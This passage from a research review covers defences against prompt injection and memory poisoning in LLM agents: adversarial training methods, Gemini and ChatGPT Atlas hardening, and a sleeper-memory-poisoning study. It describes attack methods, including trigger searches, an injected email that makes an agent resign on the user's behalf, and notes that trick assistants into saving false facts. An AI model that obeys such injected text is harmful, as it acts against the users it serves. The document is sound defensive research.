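RETA also made the agent slower and slightly less likely to complete tasks. Under adaptive attack, the RETA version of Qwen completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model and 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. Its benign utility was 60.8%, close to the undefended model's 61.9%. The agent writes out its reasoning whenever it runs, which takes time. On ordinary tasks, RETA took two to three times as long as the undefended model in every AgentDojo suite.

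He et al. ran all their experiments on eight A100 processors and limited each of the two training stages to 250 steps, which they call a modest number for training agents this way. They don't give the hours, so the total can't be compared with SecPO's 288 GPU-hours. The computation also includes a full agent run for every candidate injection, plus calls to the models that describe and judge strategies.

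RETA's resistance carried over to two other benchmarks with different tasks and tools. On ASB, attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against RETA, compared with 16.2% against Meta-SecAlign. On InjecAgent's own benchmark, the rates were 0.1% and 4.2%. These results are better evidence of transfer across tasks than across attack strategies, since three of ASB's five attack types were among the six that RETA's attacker started from.

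### ARLAS: keeping old attackers in training

RETA rewards a single attacker for producing varied attacks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a method that instead gets variety from a succession of attackers. ARLAS trains an attacker and an agent together. The agent does tasks on simulated web pages while holding a user's private details, and the attacker adds text to the pages to try to make the agent leak those details.

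If the agent and the attacker each train only against the other's latest version, they can get stuck in a cycle. The agent learns to resist a new attack but forgets how to resist an old one, and the attacker then goes back to the old one. ARLAS avoids this by training the agent against attackers drawn at random from all the earlier versions. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so its training doesn't favor attacks that work only on older agents.

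The SecPO paper dismisses ARLAS because it improved security on AgentDojo by about 1%. ARLAS's results support that figure if it means percentage points. ASR fell from 6.3% to 5.4% on Gemma3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% on Qwen3 14B. But the undefended models already resisted most of these attacks, so there was little room to improve. AgentDojo also tested transfer, since all the training was on web pages.

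On unseen tasks in the web environment, the gain on Gemma was much larger. The strongest attacker succeeded in 55% of episodes against the undefended model and 34% against the ARLAS agent. Keeping older attackers in training evidently helped, since an agent trained without them was attacked successfully in 41% of episodes, and its AgentDojo ASR was slightly higher than the undefended model's. The 1% alone therefore understates the benefit of ARLAS, but an agent that leaks private details in a third of episodes is still not secure.

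Other results suggest that the attacker improved faster than the agent. When each Gemma agent faced the attacker from the same stage of training, ASR rose from 22% after the initial imitation stage to 37% at the end. On Qwen, the strongest attacker had an ASR of 17% against the final agent, compared with 12% against the undefended one. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results on Qwen to its low starting ASR.

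The evidence that the attacks in ARLAS became more diverse is also weaker than it looks. The average distance between embeddings of all the attacks produced up to each stage rose during training, but it would also rise if every attacker repeated a single formulation, as long as successive attackers used different ones. That might still give the defender enough variety, because ARLAS keeps all the attackers in use.

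### CoER: training against past opponents, then copying stronger models

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps old versions of both the attacker and the defender. The attacker can inject text at several points in the same task and revise each injection after seeing how the agent responded to the previous one. The defender gets a positive reward only if it completes the user's task safely.

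After this joint training, Zhang and colleagues run the saved attackers against two larger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They keep the runs in which the larger model resisted the attack and finished the task, and fine-tune the defender on 5,760 demonstrations. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on 1,187 cases, averaged over three evaluation runs. "Safe completion" means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed, which avoids the double counting in most measures of utility under attack.

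| Training | Adaptive ASR | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations from larger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past opponents made only a small difference here, and about a quarter of the attacks still worked after joint training. Most of the improvement came with the demonstrations. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, without joint training. Its ASR was 15.0%, well below the rate after joint training alone. One of the larger models, GLM-5.2, already had an ASR of only 0.4% on the same cases, so the defender may largely have been copying resistance that another developer had already built.

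Joint training still added to what copying achieved, through both its attacks and the better starting point it provided. Training the original model on demonstrations collected under the trained attackers lowered its ASR to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained defender lowered ASR to 0.25%.

But most of these figures come from attackers related to the ones used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished defender, and its success rate never exceeded 0.6%, but it started from an attacker saved during joint training. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted the injections. ASR was 37.4% for the undefended model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations had nearly eliminated the familiar attacks, but here they lowered ASR by only 1.7 percentage points. The tasks differ too, so the attacker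 may not explain the whole gap, but Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs missed.

The RETA paper lists two of the method's limitations as the cost of generating demonstrations and the dependence on stronger models. A developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to copy.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to a wider range of agent tasks and attack types, and reports better resistance without a loss of general ability.

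### LocalAlign: making the wrong answer more tempting

Searching for attacks takes a lot of compute. Varying the attacker's goal is an alternative that takes less. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Meta-SecAlign's training data, the answer the attacker wants is usually very different from the correct one. In its example, the user asks a true-or-false question about whether a forecast is for a sunny day, and the correct answer is "True". A typical injected task is to multiply a number, with the answer "98". A model can learn to avoid "98" without learning to tell the user's question from an injected task.

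LocalAlign uses a language model to write an injected task whose answer is wrong but close to the right one. In the forecast example, the injected task might ask whether it will rain, so that the answer is "False". The injected task must lead directly to the wrong answer, which is meant to stop the model being trained from learning to ignore ordinary changes in the data. Writing each example takes one call to the language model. Training gives more weight to examples in which the wrong answer is closer to the right one.

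RETA addresses a weakness of both Meta-SecAlign and SecPO against injections close in subject to the user's task. On Qasper, a dataset absent from training, prompt-engineered attacks had an ASR of 7.0% against RETA and 45.0% against Meta-SecAlign. When Gong and colleagues adapted those attacks to the defence, the rates rose to 9.0% and 56.0%. They also tested GCG, the gradient-based search, but not the searches guided by language models that were most effective against Meta-SecAlign.

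Gong and colleagues avoid a search because they estimate it would increase the compute needed for training more than ten-thousandfold. Their estimate assumes that the search tries replacement tokens one at a time. SecPO's search rewrites whole injections and took about 72 times Meta-SecAlign's GPU time, not counting calls to commercial models. LocalAlign still needs far less compute, but a search is less prohibitive than Gong and colleagues suggest.

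The idea fits the false invoice preference well because the harmful action is very close to the right one. An agent that obeys the preference sends the correct invoice to the correct customer but adds one more recipient.

### Matching the model's internal state

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, leave the attacks narrow and change what the model learns from them. They train on 500 injections made from simple templates, along with 500 harmless prompts. Each injected prompt $x_{\text{inj}}$ has a clean version $x_{\text{clean}}$, and the two end with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal state at those tokens match the undefended model's state on the clean prompt:

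$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell, t] - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell, t] \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h[\ell, t]$ is the vector the model computes at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The sum covers all layers but only about six tokens. If the vectors match, the model begins its answer in nearly the same state as if it had never read the injection. Like SecPO, the method uses the undefended model's reaction to the clean input as its target, but it compares internal vectors instead of the probabilities of two answers.

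This keeps the computation needed for training low, even for models that reason at length before answering. Training on outputs requires the developer to generate and train on hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning for each example. Shah and colleagues need only the two prompts, and can compute the clean prompt's vectors once and reuse them.

One experiment compared activation training with output training, using the same prompts for both. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, output training looked better against one set of fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for activation training. But when an attacker was trained by reinforcement learning on each defended model, the attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training.

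Activation training also did better under adaptive attack on three of the other four models. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, where output training resisted more attacks but did much worse on ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method gave much protection against adaptive attacks, although both had brought ASR near zero on the fixed attacks. In the adaptive tests, each model responded to a single prompt and the attacker tried to make it print "Hacked!", so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has to use tools over many steps.

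## Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas: adversarial training in deployed products

The methods covered so far come mostly from researchers who train open models and publish the details. Google and OpenAI have also trained models on injections and deployed them in products, but they have published much less detail. Their results concern prompt injection, not memory poisoning.

### One trigger for many conversations

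*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the findings to train Gemini 2.5. In a typical test, the conversation already contains the user's passport number, and the user asks for a summary of their latest email. That email contains the attacker's text, called a trigger. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses its email tool to send the passport number to the attacker.

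The attacker knows neither the passport number nor the earlier conversation, so one trigger has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers wrote 2,000 prompts with different conversations, developed triggers on some of them and tested the triggers on others. ASR here is the share of test conversations in which the best trigger worked. The attacker gets one attempt per conversation, after hundreds or thousands of practice queries. (Shi and colleagues chose the best trigger by its score on the test conversations themselves, which slightly favours the attacker.)

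The researchers searched for triggers in three ways. In Actor-Critic, one model writes triggers and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the harmful call. Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the harmful call more likely. TAP sees only Gemini's responses. Checking whether the harmful call happened doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, so they modified TAP to score each response by how many characters separated it from the call they wanted.

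At least one of these methods found a trigger that worked in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Creating a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

A training set needs far more triggers than the handful that is enough for an attack. Shi and colleagues therefore had a language model adapt successful triggers to new situations, which produced many thousands more. They placed these in varied conversations with a wide range of tools.

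To get safe responses to train on, Google reran the attacked conversations with the untrusted text followed by a warning not to reveal private information. It kept the responses in which the attack failed and the model still did what the user had asked, then trained the model to give those responses without the warning. Google also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared responses.

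This approach falls between fixed-example training and full adversarial training. The attacks came from a search, but Shi and colleagues don't describe repeating it as the model's weights changed. They trained on attacks that used the email tool and kept the calendar tool for testing. After training, they searched for new triggers against Gemini 2.5.

| Tool the attacker exploits | Search method | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
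|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The fall is nearly the same for both tools, largely because Beam Search, which produces strings of random tokens, stopped working. The training transferred less well to the calendar against the two methods that write ordinary sentences. Their average ASR fell from 83% to 47% on email, but only from 98% to 77% on the calendar. An attacker using TAP could still write a single calendar entry that worked on 94.6% of the test conversations.

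The model looked much more robust against attacks left over from Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts with old triggers and five tools absent from training, ASR fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that without new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The calendar tests show some transfer to a new tool, but they don't measure transfer to a new kind of attack, because the same three search methods produced both the training and the test triggers. Shi and colleagues say protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified.

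### Separating the training from everything else

The Gemini tests left out the filters and other safeguards in the public product, so those can't explain the improvement. But Gemini 2.5 was newer and more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Google published no results for a Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial examples. In Google's earlier tests, greater capability alone had not made models more resistant, and some models that followed instructions better were easier to attack. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

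The evidence on utility has the same gap. Google cites the trained model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. That score put the model level with other top models, which rules out serious damage but not a small loss. Votes on chat answers are also weak evidence of whether an agent still completes its tasks.

In the calendar scenario, the warning alone protected against TAP better than the training alone. Gemini 2.0, without adversarial training but with the warning, had an ASR of 10.8%, even though the attacker could adapt to the warning. Gemini 2.5 without the warning had an ASR of 94.6%, although it had been trained on responses written with that same warning in place. With both the training and the warning, the ASR was 6.2%.

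The warning suits this test unusually well because it forbids what the attacker wants. It could also stop users from deliberately sharing private details with people they trust, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against attacks with several steps. Even so, the result supports their view that training should be one of several layers of defence.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

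ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work on this agent. Before choosing a final injection, the attacker can test drafts in a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced, and revise them. Seeing the agent's private reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who wouldn't have that access.

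In one example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. It published no success rates from before or after the update.

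Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a stronger attacker and gave some figures. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models. It gets a reward when an attack works, and the defenders get one for resisting and finishing their task. The research paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents this self-play algorithm. Training against many defenders may help avoid the repetitive attacks that He and colleagues got from a single attacker, but the announcement includes no measure of how varied the attacks were.

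In OpenAI's copy of a public competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also practised on a close simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker with a good enough copy of someone's agent may therefore need few attempts on the real one.

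OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. Some attack strategies may succeed much more often than that average. For one family of attacks, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", OpenAI says only that the success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%.

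### Why the cost comes back

Both companies follow roughly the same cycle. They search for attacks on the current model, train the next one on the attacks that worked, check that it is still useful, release it and attack again. OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers on every production model since GPT-5.3.

The search for new attacks has to continue because successful training makes its own data less useful. Once GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, training on them could do little more to improve it. SecPO's search ran into the same problem within a single training run. OpenAI responds by training a stronger attacker, and it says that further training has uncovered new threats to existing models. It also plans to copy strategies that outsiders use in real attacks and add them to the cycle. It expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will probably never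 be fully solved.

A developer can reuse old attacks on a new model and use one trained attacker for several releases. But Gemini 2.5's 18% on old triggers shows that results on saved attacks are a poor guide to what a new search would find.

Neither company has published how much compute or money a full cycle takes. Google gives no training time, hardware or price, and OpenAI's account of Atlas gives no figures for compute or money. OpenAI says the compute for GPT-Red was on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (the training that turns a raw language model into a product), but gives no figure in GPU-hours or dollars.

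The remaining cost estimates are inferences. Google's main test of Gemini 2.0 used three search methods in each of 12 scenarios. At $10 per search, all 36 searches would have cost at most $360. Google tested more scenarios than it reported, but the searches still look cheap, and it added the resulting examples to training it was going to do anyway. Staff time was probably a larger expense. GPT-Red must have cost far more, and it almost certainly used far more compute than the 288 GPU-hours of SecPO's published recipe. The cost of a cycle therefore depends mostly on how strong an attacker the developer wants to train against. Training against triggers that cost $10 to find left Gemini 2.5 vulnerable to other triggers that cost the same.

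### Results for the 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports the newest results from this training. Both tests in the table use indirect injections, which arrive in emails, files or web pages, as memory poison usually does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 did worse on indirect injections than on direct ones.

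| Test | Attempts | ASR, previous model | ASR, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's injections | Average over single attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems. Its attacks came from competitions in the first part of 2026, so the set of attacks was fixed before Astra's release. The two rows count attempts differently, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. If all 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. By that measure, Astra cut the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 18 for GPT-Red's.

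We would expect this pattern if the training helped most against the attacker it used and less, though still considerably, against others. The tasks also differ, however, so this isn't proof. The Gray Swan figure also comes from what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker covering several developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models had only slightly higher rates, while Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model, was at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.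 The tracker may use a different set of attacks from OpenAI's system card, so Gemini's 2.3% and Astra's 8.5% don't establish that Gemini is safer. The tracker also doesn't show how much of Gemini's low rate comes from training.

A low attack success rate may not hold against an attacker who targets one product. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which no attack on its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. It reports that an independent researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

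### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a released model can attack it, and Gray Swan's results are good evidence that some deployed agents have become harder to hijack. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out whether this resistance transfers to new strategies, because they don't know what was in the training and so can't tell which attacks were held out. As a company collects more published attacks for training, its results on published attacks reveal less about transfer.

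OpenAI could publish a better test of prompt injection without revealing its attacks. In the Astra system card's static jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the model still refused at high rates. The card describes no such split for prompt injection.

Comparing the companies' models with an open one gives a rough idea of how much the companies' extra resources help. On the fixed attacks in DTaP, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and cite 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 7.6% for their own 27-billion-parameter model. Each model ran in different agent software, which can affect the results, and GPT-5.5 came out before OpenAI had finished GPT-Red. But the comparison gives no sign that the unpublished methods of the time worked much better than a published one.

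These tests don't cover persistent memory. Gemini's test conversations had up to ten earlier turns, but these were part of a single input, and the attack had to work through one additional tool call. The Atlas email stayed in the inbox until a later request, but the agent then read the original email, with its sender still visible. The Astra card's prompt-injection section covers coding, tool use and computer use, but reports no test in which an agent saves an injection and acts on it in a later session.

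The card's closest test to memory poisoning is one of whether agents obey messages left by other agents. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task and stored a simulated message board in the browser's cache, with instructions such as to reveal private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. As with a poisoned memory, the text was already stored when the task began. But the model had not written it, and a stranger's request to reveal private information is easier to recognise as an attack than a note saying that the user likes invoices copied to a second address.

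## Sleeper memory poisoning: defensive prompts refined against attacks

Google's and OpenAI's published tests don't cover memory that lasts between sessions. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested this kind of memory in six leading models. In their attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, a user uploads a document and asks a question about it. Text in the document leads the assistant to save a false fact about the user. That fact influences a later conversation, when the document is no longer in the model's input.

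The researchers also tried to stop the attack by repeatedly rewriting the assistant's instructions, each time keeping the versions that resisted it better. This is similar to adversarial training but takes less compute, because it changes the prompt and not the model's weights. The results concern memory poisoning, although the attack begins as a prompt injection.

### One note for every document

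The attacker adds a request to the end of the document, worded as if the user had typed it, for the assistant to save the false fact before finishing. Pulipaka and colleagues found the wording by having one language model write drafts and criticise them based on a smaller stand-in model's responses. They used the best of 30 candidates for every document and every false fact, with one attempt per case.

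The test set pairs 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false facts. In 500 of the pairs, the false fact concerns the user's beliefs, preferences or personal details, for example that the user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola. The other 200 are meant to change what an agent does, such as having it leave a liability clause out of job offers. A write to memory counts as successful only if a language model judges that the saved memory keeps the attacker's meaning.

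The attack works far more often when the note openly requests the save. In a separate test without defences, direct requests to save the fact worked in 97.5% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 95.8% on Kimi-K2.6, while notes that only mentioned the fact in passing worked in 8.3% and 3.3%. An email that mentions a liking for copied invoices might therefore fail against an assistant that chooses which memories to save, though nobody had optimised the indirect wordings.

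### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately. For the later stages, they placed false memories directly in the store so that every model faced the same number of cases. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory.

Retrieval depended mostly on that difference. When a separate language model chose the relevant memories, it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A similarity search that always returned a fixed number of records retrieved the false facts about agent actions at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. Some assistants put every memory into the model's input, so the false one is always included.

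The table gives writing rates when the assistant itself decides what to save. "Used" is the share of related requests in which a false memory already in the input influenced the model.

| Model | Beliefs and preferences: written | Beliefs and preferences: used | Agent actions: written | Agent actions: used | Agent actions: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
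| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% | not reported |

In some products, a separate memory manager selects what to save. The manager in this study received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it could save the false fact only if the answer included it. For beliefs and preferences, this setup lowered the writing rate to 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and 13.6% on Claude. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager saved the false fact in 24.3% of cases, compared with 63.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

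Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of several public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25 attempts. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these counts show that the simulation was realistic but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

### Why 60% can mean 3%

According to the study's abstract, poisoned memories caused the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. This range comes from the "used" column for agent actions, which excludes cases in which the assistant never saved or retrieved the memory. An end-to-end rate counts those cases as failed attacks, so it is the product of the rates for saving, retrieval and use.

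For GPT-5.5, with related requests, the product is $0.79 \times 0.987 \times 0.833$, or about 65%. This calculation uses a separate set of writing results, with lower rates for the GPT models than those in the table, so multiplying the table's columns doesn't give exactly the same figure. For Claude, 3 of 100 attacks led to a saved memory. The agent retrieved and used all three, so the rate of use after a successful write was 100%, while the end-to-end rate was 3%.

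The conference version of the abstract describes the 60% to 89% as a share of successful injections, but the full paper defines it as a share of retrievals. The difference is small for related requests, because the assistant nearly always retrieved the memory, but it would be large for unrelated ones.

The headline range also covers only requests related to the false memory. Across related and unrelated requests together, agents used the false memory in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The headline range matters more if the attacker can wait. A false invoice preference has no effect when the user asks about the weather, but a user who bills customers will eventually ask for an invoice.

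### Refining the instructions

The defence used GEPA, a published method for improving prompts, to write text appended to the system prompt. Each round tests a candidate text on two models. Some test cases contain a poisoned document, and in others the user asks the assistant to remember something. The model passes a case if it saves a memory only when it should. Another language model reads the failures, including the attack and what the assistant saved, and proposes a revision. GEPA keeps candidates that each do best on different cases and can merge two of them.

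In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, GEPA looks for

$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, p, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the defensive text, and the loss $L$ is 0 if the model handles case $i$ correctly and 1 if it doesn't. The attack $\delta_i$ is empty in the ordinary cases. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and only $p$ changes. (GEPA also penalises long texts.)

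The formula has no inner maximum because nobody searched for new attacks as the text improved. This makes the process closer to fixed-example training, with one change of attack partway through. In the first stage, GEPA refined the text against an early, weak version of the note until it passed about 22 of 24 validation cases. Pulipaka and colleagues then switched to their main attack, and the same text passed only 6 of 24. Twenty of the 24 cases were attacks, so the text stopped at most six of the 20. After a second stage of refinement, it passed all 24 cases.

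That is a small but clear failure to transfer between two versions of the same attack. The final text may explain why, because it combines a sound general rule, that only the user's own typed request can authorise a save, with a description of how an injected note usually looks: a phrase that changes the subject, a request to save something to a profile, a request for confirmation and an instruction to carry on with the document. The revising model was told to write general rules, but it also described features of the attack it had seen.

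The two stages took 732 evaluations, compared with about 4.6 million candidate injections in SecPO's training run. The units aren't identical, but the two stages clearly needed less computing. Unlike weight training, the prompt gives the assistant an extra 1,974 characters, perhaps 500 tokens, to read in every conversation.

With the defensive prompts in place, every model still saved a memory in at least 98.6% of 70 direct requests to remember something. None of those requests involved a document, so the test can't show whether an assistant with these prompts would still obey a user who uploads a supplier's letter and asks it to remember the new address.

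### After the attacker adapted

For the adaptive test, Pulipaka and colleagues reran their attack search with the defence in place, so the search revised its drafts based on how the stand-in model behaved under the defended prompt. They compared GEPA's text with simpler defences. "Hardening" is a short, hand-written warning against saving memories from outside content. "Spotlighting" puts markers around the document and adds a reminder not to trust it. The table gives writing rates for beliefs and preferences, with one attempt per case.

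| Model | No defence | GEPA, original attack | GEPA, adapted attack | Hardening and spotlighting, original attack | Hardening and spotlighting, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
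| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

GEPA's text appears to protect all six models against the original attack. Against the adapted attack, it still works on Claude and Gemini and very nearly works on GPT-5.4, but it fails on Kimi in about two thirds of cases. The pattern for agent actions was similar but milder, with Kimi's rate rising from 2.5% to 37.5%, GPT-5.5's from 2.0% to 7.0% and DeepSeek's from zero to 4.0%.

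Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts protect some models much better than others and can be brittle once the attacker adapts. The best defence also differs between models. GEPA's text worked better than the alternative for DeepSeek but much worse for Kimi. The hand-written warning alone cut Gemini's rate from 88.6% to zero but left GPT-5.4's at 96.8%. They report no test of GEPA's text combined with spotlighting, which might protect more models than either alone.

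Leong (2026) found that prompt hardening helped less on nine open models, lowering the success rate of delayed memory attacks from 88.6% to about 77%.

GEPA refined the defensive prompt partly on Kimi-K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi-K2.6, so unfamiliarity with the model is a poor explanation for the prompt's failure on K2.6. On K2.5, the adapted attack still caused a memory write in 38% of cases.

Kimi's low rate with spotlighting also depends on where the attack appears in the document. The attacks in the table came at the end. In a further test on 100 documents, with spotlighting but no hardening, Pulipaka and colleagues moved the adapted note to other positions. Kimi's writing rate was 3% with the note at the end and 53% to 61% with it inside the text. GPT-5.5's rate never exceeded 8%. SecAlign's training had a related weakness, since the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came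 last.

These adaptive attacks were fairly weak compared with those in the prompt-injection tests. The attacker used a small stand-in model, chose the same wording for every case and got one attempt at each. In the searches against SecPO, the attacker could observe the target and revise each injection up to 800 times. The adapted notes were also tailored to imitate spotlighting's markers, which GEPA's text doesn't use. The zeros for Claude and Gemini are encouraging, but they don't show what a more persistent attacker could do.

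### Detecting the poisoned document

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested two ways of catching the attack before the assistant acts on it. In the first, an open model scans each document and marks where any injected text begins and ends, so that software can remove only that text. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of poisoned documents, located the injected text in about 96% to 99% of them, and raised no false alarms. Two smaller Gemma models located the text far less often. The injections came from 20 prepared templates that were not adapted to the scanner.

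The other method uses the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing a document. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. The better probes had an AUROC above 0.95 after training on 125 documents, each in clean and poisoned versions.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC alone does not determine how many attacks the probe would catch, because that also depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about half of the poisoned documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of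 0.99 would catch about 83%. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, the 0.95 probe would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Moving the note from the end of the document to a random place changed the probes' AUROC by less than 0.005. But the study did not test the probes against attacks designed to evade them. An attacker who knew about the probe could search for wordings that lead to a save while producing ordinary-looking activations.

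A probe with a high AUROC detects that a document contains an injection, but doesn't show that the model will obey it. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the six open models with probes, never saved a false memory in 250 attempts, yet its probes were among the most accurate. Detecting injections is useful for a filter, and the probes' accuracy suggests that models often represent the difference between clean and poisoned documents even when they go on to save the false fact.

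### What this implies for training the weights

A good prompt can take several models from failing almost every time to almost never failing, so those models can already distinguish a user's request from a note in a document when reminded to. Adversarial training might make that behaviour permanent. The training answers could be generated using GEPA's prompt, as Gemini's were using a warning in the prompt, but the study did not train any assistants.

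The experiment also adds to the evidence that any defence refined on a fixed attack, whether in a prompt or in the weights, should be tested against new attacks before anyone trusts it. It doesn't show how large the gap between the fixed attack and new ones would be after training.

Kimi's 64.6% doesn't predict how Kimi would do after adversarial training. A defensive prompt has to counteract the attacker's text from within the same input, while training changes how the model processes that input. Earlier comparisons of the two had mixed results. In CrAIBench, fine-tuning stopped nearly all the false memories, while prompts stopped about 30%. In Google's calendar test, a warning protected Gemini far better than adversarial training did.

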